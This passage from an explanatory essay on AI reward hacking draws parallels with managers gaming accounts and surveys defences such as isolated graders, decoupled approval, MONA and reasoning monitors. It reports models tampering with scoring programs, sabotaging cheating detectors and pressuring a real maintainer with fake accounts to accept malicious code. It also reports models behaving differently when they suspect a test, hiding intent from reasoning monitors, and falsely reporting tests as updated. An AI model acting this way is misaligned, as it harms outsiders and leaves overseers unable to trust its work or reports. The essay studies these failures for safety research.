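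The behaviour was very rare, and the researchers had designed the earlier tasks to encourage it. But the model had not practised changing its reward, so it must have extended what it learned from milder forms of cheating.

The testing organisation METR found much higher rates in ordinary evaluations. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent) on AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (under 1 per cent) on a broader set of software tasks. In some runs the model tampered with how the scoring program measured its work. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks partly because the model could see the scoring program in them.

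METR also asked o3 whether the user would have wanted such behaviour, and it answered no all ten times. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot lacked the norms that an employee would use to fill gaps in a contract, whereas o3 could state the norm correctly and still broke it when doing so raised its score.

Anthropic then examined whether learning to cheat on tests affects other behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat and trained it on real programming tasks that they knew it could exploit. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious people and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases,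 which would also have weakened the evaluators of future models.

Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct continued when it worked as an agent. The researchers had given the model the knowledge and opportunities to cheat, so the study shows what can follow from cheating but not how often it arises in normal training. The misconduct spread far less when the training instructions had told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. What the model learned therefore seems to have depended on whether exploiting the tests broke a rule.

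Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in two models that others had trained to cheat. They measured how far each model's programming style shifted towards what it believed the grader preferred. Training to cheat increased the shift from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Such training can thus make a model more responsive to graders in general.

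### Pressing a project maintainer for approval

An agent may also need the approval of someone who has no say in its score. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

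In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test, but accepting the code would have helped the model complete the challenge. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

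When the institute first disclosed the incident, its researchers did not yet know when Mythos 5 had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If it believed this, it was mistaken, which is less worrying than knowingly deceiving a stranger.

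Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the run with simulated responses, so that nothing reached the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 replays.

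The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They called this motivated reasoning and thought it probably came from training that favoured finishing tasks. They had no information about that training, so their evidence for the cause is indirect.

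The institute's researchers also built 100 simulated challenges to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs, while the rates for seven other models ranged from zero to 32 per cent. In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that its conduct might be under test, so there is little sign that it was trying to please the testers. It seems to have treated the maintainer's approval as one more step in the task. When it gave up on an attack, it usually cited a practical obstacle, and much less often the harm the attack might do.

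## Whether more capable agents put more effort into influence

Mythos 5 usually gave up on an attack because of a practical obstacle, so a more skilled model might have finished more attacks. But a more skilled model might also have completed the challenge honestly, without needing the maintainer's approval. Greater ability makes an agent better at both doing the work and influencing its evaluation, and how it divides its effort between the two depends partly on the evaluator.

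### A model of how agents divide their effort

Suppose an agent receives

score = a·e + λ·b·m,

where e is effort on the work, m is effort on influence, and a and b are the agent's skill at each. λ is the evaluator's susceptibility. If it is 0, influence has no effect on the score, and if it is 1, skilful influence counts as much as equally skilful work. The effort costs the agent e²/2 + m²/2.

The agent adds each kind of effort until another unit would cost as much as it adds to the score, which gives e = a and m = λb. Influence therefore makes up λb/(a + λb) of all effort and inflates the score by (λb)².

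With a = 2, b = 1 and λ = ½, the agent puts in 2 units of work and ½ a unit of influence. Influence takes 20 per cent of the effort and adds 0.25 to a score that would otherwise be 4. If both skills double, the agent puts in twice as much of each kind of effort, so influence still takes 20 per cent. But each unit of influence is also twice as effective, so the inflation rises from 0.25 to 1.

| Change from the starting point | Work (e) | Influence (m) | Influence's share of effort | Inflation of the score |
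|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.25 |
| Both skills double | 4 | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| Only skill at influence doubles | 2 | 1 | 33% | 1 |
| Only susceptibility doubles | 2 | 1 | 33% | 1 |
| Both skills double, susceptibility halves | 4 | 0.5 | 11% | 0.25 |
| Both skills double, evaluator credits at most 4 units of output | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |

When both skills double, the agent's real output also rises fourfold, from 4 to 16, so inflation still makes up about 6 per cent of the score. Whether the problem has become worse depends on what the error costs. Overvaluing a company by 6 per cent costs investors $6 million if it is worth $100 million and $60 million if it is worth $1 billion. An evaluator who knew a, b and λ could subtract the inflation, as in the signal-jamming model, but evaluators may know little about how good a new, more capable agent is at influence.

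### What would increase the share

As an agent becomes more capable, it puts a larger share of its effort into influence if its skill at influence grows faster than its skill at the work. A course in public speaking would help Ruth argue her case without helping her settle claims any faster. For an AI system, b also depends on how hard the grader is to manipulate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play the word game Wordle and hid a file containing the answer. The difficulty levels ranged from a file that was easy to find to one that was encrypted and buried among many folders. The models cheated less as the file became harder to reach, and two of them cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. A more skilled successor might get past the same barriers without being any more willing to cheat.

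A rise in susceptibility has the same effect, and it can happen even if the evaluator stays the same. A more capable agent's work is often harder to check, and an evaluator who cannot follow it has to rely more on how convincing it looks. Developers can respond by improving the grader along with the model. In the table, halving susceptibility exactly offsets the agent's greater skill at influence.

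Larger graders may be less susceptible to influence, but not always. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a model against reward models of different sizes. When the reward model had 7 billion weights, the trained model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. When it had 72 billion, answer length was much more stable. But *HARVE* (2026) compared eight reward models from several families and found that one with 20 billion weights was easier to fool than several smaller ones.

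As agents become more capable, influence also takes a larger share of their effort if the evaluator cannot recognise further improvements in quality. Suppose the evaluator gives no credit for more than 4 units of output. An agent with twice the original skill at both work and influence reaches that limit with 1 unit of work. More work would gain it nothing, but influence still improves its evaluation, so it spends half its effort on influence. If both skills double again, work falls to ½ unit and influence rises to 2, or 80 per cent of the total. Human raters could reach such a limit once AI systems surpass them, because they may be unable to tell very good work from excellent work.

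A fixed time budget can reverse these results. Suppose the agent has at most 2 units of effort to divide between work and influence, just as an employee has limited hours and an AI system may have limited computing time. At the original skill levels, the agent spends 1.75 units on work and 0.25 on influence. After both skills double, it spends all its time on work, because time spent on influence would now sacrifice too much output. If the evaluator credits only 4 units of output, however, the agent again finishes the useful work in half its time and spends the other half on influence.

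All these calculations assume that the agent cares only about the score. Ruth might refuse to flatter her manager no matter how good she would be at it, and training can make an AI system more or less willing to cheat. This reluctance has much the same effect as making influence harder, and it need not change with ability.

### Able managers and the quality of accounts

In *Managerial Ability and Earnings Quality* (2013), Peter Demerjian, Baruch Lev, Melissa Lewis and Sarah McVay found that companies with abler managers had more reliable accounts, even though such managers might also be good at distorting them. They measured ability by how efficiently a company was run, as de Vaan and DiPrete did, after allowing for advantages such as size. Companies with abler managers restated their accounts less often and made smaller errors in estimating unpaid bills, and their profits were a better guide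 to later profits.

Part of this result may reflect competence more than honesty. A manager who knows the customers well will better estimate which ones will pay, even if the manager is as willing as others to bias the accounts. Xuerong Huang and Li Sun's *Managerial Ability and Real Earnings Management* (2017) gives better evidence about willingness. It found that more able managers relied less on business decisions that raise short-term profit.

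However, Demerjian, Lewis-Western and McVay found in *How Does Intentional Earnings Smoothing Vary With Managerial Ability?* (2020) that more capable managers were more likely to smooth profits deliberately, moving them from good years to bad ones. Smoothing can help investors see a company's long-run profitability, but it can also hide problems. More capable managers may therefore avoid crude errors and still shape the figures.

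Selection makes all these comparisons uncertain. A stable business is easier both to run efficiently and to account for, so its manager may look able and honest because of the business. Selection can also work the other way. Jennifer Francis and colleagues reported in *CEO Reputation and Earnings Quality* (2008) that companies with more famous chief executives had lower-quality earnings. Their evidence suggested that companies whose results were already hard to measure tended to hire famous executives.

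Reputation may discourage able managers from distorting accounts, because they have more future pay to lose in a scandal, but it may also weaken supervision. In *Superstar CEOs* (2009), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate compared chief executives who won prestigious business awards with similar executives who did not. After the awards, the winners' companies performed worse and managed their earnings more, while the winners' pay rose. These effects were strongest where governance was weak. An award raises executives' status but not their ability, so this change looks more like a rise in λ than in b. The winners may also have been trying to live up to results that were partly luck.

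### Cheating rates across AI models

Early AI experiments suggested that capability made cheating worse. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues found that more capable systems often scored higher on a flawed reward but did the intended task less well. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues found that after enough training against a reward model, real quality fell while the score kept rising, although the effect was no worse when the model being trained was larger. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that harder training and more capable models can widen the gap between the score and what the designers want.

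Cheating rates vary too much among current models for capability alone to explain them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
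| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available and cheated least. Small differences in the table could be due to chance, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large for chance to explain. Gray Swan also counts some misconduct that does not involve deceiving a grader, such as when an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

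UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* likewise reports no consistent relationship between how capable models were and how often they tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, though every model examined tried at least some of the time. The institute concluded that training methods, including those meant to make models behave well, have a large effect. It also warned that the damage could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find ways of cheating that are more harmful and harder to detect. In the effort model, inflation also rises when both skills double, although the share of effort spent on influence does not.

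The same models, with the same abilities, can also cheat at very different rates in different circumstances. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that strict instructions lowered the average rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six models working in teams. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

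### Training models of different sizes in the same way

Models from different companies differ in training as well as capability, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of capability. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights the same training in answering medical questions. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger AI judges checked the same answers, but their verdicts did not affect the training.

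At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of this credit was undeserved, meaning that all three judges rejected it. For all three models, this share started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. This resembles the case in which both skills double, since the undeserved share was just as high for larger models as for smaller ones.

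The choice of grader made much more difference. When the smallest model trained with a stronger grader, the undeserved share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. But even that grader could not make up for what the criteria left out. Judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the criteria and the original model's answers when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete, which the grader rewarded, but also less accurate and less concise, which it overlooked.

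In a different task, larger models cheated less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of the same model to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The reward strongly favoured refusals, so a model could score well by refusing harmless questions. A separate AI judge classed 42.6 per cent of the answers from the model with 2 billion weights as reward hacking, compared with 33.2 per cent at 4 billion, 19.1 per cent at 8 billion and 18.3 per cent at 32 billion.

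One possible reason is that refusing takes no skill, so a larger model can improve at the real task without getting better at this form of cheating. In the effort model, influence's share falls if a rises while b stays the same. The reward was still unsafe for the largest model, since the judge rated 54.9 per cent of that model's answers as worse than its answers before this training. Adding a comparison with reference answers to the reward lowered the cheating rate to 25.5 per cent for the smallest model and 11.9 per cent for the largest.

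A more capable model may also find a flaw in its reward sooner. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment with a fake reward that models could exploit by using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited it sooner than models that did not, but both kinds eventually exploited it almost as much as possible.

Models of almost the same size can respond differently to the same training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on number puzzles that they could solve by cheating, then tested them on other programming problems. All three cheated more after training, but by different amounts. Reinforcement learning raised one model's rate of cheating from 3 to 17 per cent. Something other than size must explain most of the difference between the models.

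These experiments test the effect of capability most directly, and they don't support the idea that larger models always cheat more. But none of the trained models had more than 32 billion weights, and the flaws were fairly easy to exploit. The results may not hold for a leading model that can plan over many steps and figure out how its grader works.

### When a model recognises the test

A low cheating rate is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, can break this link. If q is the chance that the model suspects a test, then

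measured rate = (1 − q) × rate without suspicion + q × rate with suspicion.

Suppose a model cheats in 40 per cent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 10 per cent of test runs, testers will measure a cheating rate of 36 per cent. If its successor follows the same pattern but suspects a test in 90 per cent of test runs, they will measure 4 per cent. The apparent improvement would disappear in ordinary use if the successor rarely suspected a test there.

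In simulated challenges built by Järviniemi and colleagues, the rate of attempts to deliver malicious code rose across OpenAI's models from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 60 per cent for Mythos 5. The researchers thought that growing capability might partly explain the increases, because some of the earlier models had stopped mainly when they met practical barriers.

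The rate then fell to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But these later models were much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they would behave as their developers intended, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the fall is explained by training or by the models' awareness of being tested.

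Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of the institute's runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model may attack more readily when it believes no real person is involved, so Astra's attack rate of 32 per cent could be too high. The July incident is a reason not to dismiss such results, since Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing him as simulated.

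Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in two ways. They count how often it mentions a test in its reasoning or output, or they ask it directly whether it is in one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls the first measure unprompted and the second prompted, and their results can differ widely. Mythos 5 rarely raised the possibility of an alignment test while it worked, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified such a test in 45 per cent of its answers. The question may have given the model the idea, or the model may have already suspected a test without writing it down.

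More capable models also seem better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used simple detectors to read models' internal activity and found stronger signs of test awareness in larger models across four families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that such detectors may partly be picking up the format of the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that models with under 14 billion weights recognise tests mostly by their format, though context matters more for the largest of these. Rewriting a test to look less like an exam may therefore help less with larger models.

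If models' awareness of being tested keeps rising with capability, tests will understate cheating most for the most capable models, and a real increase in cheating could look like no trend. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Records of ordinary use avoid much of this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent. In one session, an agent told to update a set of tests deleted one it could not get to work, then reported that it had updated them all. The figure is not comparable with Gray Swan's, because users set different tasks and the researchers could count only the misrepresentation they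 detected.

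## Which safeguards against influence work on AI systems

Organisations protect decisions about people by fixing rules in advance, hiding who will judge, and giving evaluators better information. Developers can use versions of all three on AI systems. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) argue that a system has a reason to tamper with its reward only if it can change the scoring process and the change would raise its score. Developers can therefore remove that reason by shutting the system out of the process, or by designing training so that tampering doesn't raise the score. Their analysis leaves out systems that exploit a badly chosen measure without touching the scoring process, and those need other remedies.

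### Fixed tests and criteria

Automatic tests are the AI counterpart of a rigid rule. Persuasion does not work on them, but a fixed measure can still be the wrong one, as Sears found when it paid mechanics according to the repairs customers authorised.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer legal questions from a reward based on surface features of the writing. Its answers grew longer, with more citations and jargon, but it mostly stopped committing to a conclusion. On 84 test questions, the share of answers in the required form fell by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the whole fall in accuracy. The reward had no penalty for failing to answer, so avoiding a conclusion was the best strategy. Adding a penalty would remove that strategy, but the designers would first have to recognize the need for one.

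Strict tests can also reject good work. Some graders run without internet access and contain only the software packages that the reference solution needs. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) notes that a correct solution needing a different version of a package may then fail to run and be marked wrong. If developers train on that verdict, they discourage the model from solving the problem in its own way. A seniority rule has a similar drawback when the better candidate is less senior.

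### Hidden criteria and varied graders

Developers can also hide how they will judge the work, as the Chinese experiment hid who would judge it. *sudo L7* (2026), a test for coding agents, copies the scoring criteria into the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished. Developers can also keep some tests out of training. If a model's score rises on the training tests but not on the held-out ones, it is probably exploiting the training tests. This comparison becomes less useful if developers repeatedly choose the version that scores best on the held-out tests, because those tests then become a target too.

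Assigning graders at random reduces the reward for pleasing any one of them. In the earlier example, a model flattered users in 1 per cent of its answers, and training against a grader that scored flattering answers half a point higher raised this to 60 per cent. The table shows what the same training would do if each answer went to one of four graders at random. Graders that do not reward flattery do not penalise it either.

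| Graders that reward flattery | Average advantage of flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.125 points | 3.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.25 points | 11% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.375 points | 30% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.5 points | 60% |

The draw does not help if all four graders share the weakness. This is a risk because developers often build graders from similar models and similar human ratings. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models made similar errors. The two graders in Wang and colleagues' experiment rewarded different habits, so a draw between them would have weakened the reward for each habit, but neither grader checked whether answers were true.

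Flattery more than triples even in the top row. The Chinese civil servants had limited time, so when courting one supervisor brought less benefit, they had a reason to do other work. A model gives up almost nothing by adding a compliment to an answer, and training will strengthen the habit as long as the average reward for it is positive. A grader that penalizes flattery would help more than several that ignore it.

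### Keeping the agent out of the scoring

An agent has the most control over its score when it grades itself. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own work. When one model's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while the measured quality stayed near 0.05. When the reward was an outside score, quality reached about 0.20.

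The researchers also had the model grade itself without letting the grade affect its reward. It still overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade counted. This inflation almost disappeared on arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, where the right answer is clear. Separating the grade from the reward therefore removed the incentive to inflate the grade, but did not make the model a good judge of summaries.

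Coding agents can gain similar control if they are allowed to edit the scoring program. In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), small models had to improve a machine-learning program's test score, and they edited the scoring program in about half of the runs without being told to. When the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the scoring program kept elsewhere, none of these edits affected the score, but the median run took 25 to 31 per cent longer.

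In a separate test with scripted attacks, locking the scoring program did not stop the attacker from training on the test answers, and hiding the answers did not protect the scoring program. Only the two measures together blocked every attack.

Moving the scoring program elsewhere may not be enough, because a grader usually has to run the agent's code, and that code can interfere with the tests around it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SplitBench, a system that separates running the tests from judging the results. SplitBench copies the agent's finished work into a fresh environment. A separate program sends in the inputs, receives the outputs and compares them with the expected answers, which never enter that environment. To test a program that adds numbers, it might send in 7 and 5 and check that 12 comes back.

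The researchers converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench's verdicts matched those of the original graders on 98.7 per cent of agents' attempts. Of 429 attacks designed to test the converted tasks, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none.

In a harder test, the attacking agents could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75 per cent of their completed attempts. None of the others succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself. Most succeeded because the original tasks had tests that checked too little, which hiding the answers cannot fix. Even so, few companies could separate a chief executive from the compensation committee as thoroughly as SplitBench separates agents from the answers.

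### Decoupled approval

Developers cannot isolate a system from everyone who evaluates it. An assistant, for example, has to talk to its users and may influence how they rate it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a training method in which a system gains nothing by tampering, even when it can.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action that corrupts the score can raise its own reward. Under decoupled approval, the system chooses two actions independently of each other. It takes one, and a supervisor evaluates the other. Training uses only that evaluation.

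Suppose the supervisor scores working as 1 and tampering as 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the system receives. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. If the system instead uses decoupled approval and still tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 points to whichever action the system asks about, so working scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5. Training therefore favours working, even though half the scores are wrong.

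Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where agents collected apples and could move the blocks that recorded their scores. The table gives two figures where the researchers tried two learning methods.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Real performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Supervisor's approval of the action taken | 18% or 26% | 13.4 or 9.5 |
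| Decoupled approval | 6% or 12% | 13.7 or 11.9 |
| Score that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent probably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval came close to this rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary training, however, came from using the supervisor's approval, whether or not it was decoupled. The supervisor judged each action's long-term value, so the agent no longer gained from creating opportunities to tamper later. Penalising detected tampering failed because the agent learned to avoid the detector.

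The theory behind decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises the scores for all actions equally. Putting a user in a good mood might do this, but convincing the user that flattery is helpful would raise the score for flattery in particular. The supervisor must also be able to judge actions without seeing their results, which is harder in office work than in a simple game.

### Judging plans before their outcomes

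Long holding periods make executives wait to see how their decisions turn out before they can sell their shares. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach with AI systems, because a system may be able to manipulate how others measure the outcome. An overseer scores each step by how useful it looks for the future. Training rewards the step by that score alone and ignores later rewards, so the system gains nothing from making later evaluations easier to pass.

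In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the program then scores 1 on easy tests and 0.7 on thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, which gives 1.9 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for its own score, which is 0.9 either way, so it gives the model no incentive to write easy tests.

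The actual models behaved this way. Models given ordinary training wrote easy tests and scored high, but their programs did badly on held-out tests. Models trained with MONA scored lower but wrote better programs, even though the grader gave both the same kind of feedback.

The drawback of MONA is that a system cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In its 2016 win over the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA would struggle to learn such a move. They expected it to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

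Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied the MONA training method in a simple game where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original project's data, agents cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs after ordinary training, while MONA with a perfect overseer produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best version never cheated, but it produced the intended behaviour in only 11.9 per cent of runs, so the lack of cheating does not yet show that the agent can complete its task honestly. These were short pilot runs, and Heath attributed the failures to too little training.

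MONA also fails against influence that takes only one step, such as a flattering answer or a misleading case for a plan, and it fails when the overseer bases approval on results. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided who should get a loan. Ordinary training led it to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, while MONA did not. When approval of the summary depended on the loan decision that followed, the model conveyed nationality again.

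### Debate and AI critics

Judging a plan in advance is useful only if the evaluator can understand the plan. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed helping the evaluator through debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and the one that persuades the evaluator wins. If the answer is a 2,000-line program, the evaluator only has to decide whether the line that an opponent criticises is wrong, instead of searching the whole program for a mistake.

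Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Two models that had read each story argued for different answers. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. The debaters were supplying verifiable facts, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model of interested parties, because the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Much of an AI system's work cannot be checked so easily.

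Debate may also become less reliable as systems become more capable than their judges. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimated that oversight through debate would succeed about 52 per cent of the time against a system 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to score about ten points in every eleven games. The other three forms of oversight in the study each succeeded less than 14 per cent of the time, but 52 per cent is still too low to rely on for important decisions.

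An AI critic can help an agent improve its work and help an evaluator judge it. If the critic that gives the agent feedback also sets the score, the agent can raise its score by repeating the critic's phrases. *DeepInnovator* (2026), a system for generating research ideas, therefore uses one model to suggest improvements and another to decide whether the revised idea is better. This prevents the agent from raising its score that way, but it doesn't remove the weaknesses that the two models share.

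### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers something like the pay reports that shareholders receive. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a second model could detect cheating on programming tasks far better by reading this reasoning than by watching only the system's actions. GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model this way. The reasoning may be more candid than a pay report, because a model writes most of it to solve the task rather than to persuade a reader, provided that training does not reward the reasoning for looking good.

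The OpenAI researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this training made the models more capable and better behaved, but with more of it they learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

Google later saw a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent during training, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

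If shortcuts increased in line with those signs, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who only counted the suspicious terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was a small run and not part of any released model. But in a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Together with OpenAI's result, this is good evidence against penalising what models write in their reasoning. Developers can still use the reasoning to find faulty tests and repair them.

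Leaving a model's reasoning alone does not guarantee that the model will be candid. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in its summary instead of penalising it. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through the summary's tone. Similarly, publishing companies' peer lists did not make the lists neutral.

### Retraining and looking inside the model

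Some remedies have no human counterpart. The insurance company can change what it pays Ruth for but not what she prefers, whereas developers can try to change a model's preferences by retraining it. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, as an especially effective stage for changing Gemini's behaviour. Retraining still depends on someone recognising good behaviour in the situations that matter. For instance, the Anthropic model that had learned to cheat still sometimes misbehaved as an agent after standard safety training.

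Some systems also improve by rewriting their own stored instructions instead of changing their weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that developers can read these instructions, compare versions and restore an earlier one. Restoring an earlier version is easier than undoing a habit spread across billions of weights. But one misleading instruction can affect every later answer that uses it, so developers need to check changes before accepting them.

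Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, which may reveal things that its written reasoning leaves out. In Anthropic's experiment on Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward, which suggests that such representations can affect a model's behaviour. akulakov's blog post *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* reports that internal signals labelled "desperation" rose before a model cheated and fell afterwards. The label does not show that the model felt anything, and a blog post is weak evidence, but a reliable signal of this kind could warn developers to check a result. Training the model to suppress the signal might remove the warning without stopping the cheating, as happened with written reasoning.
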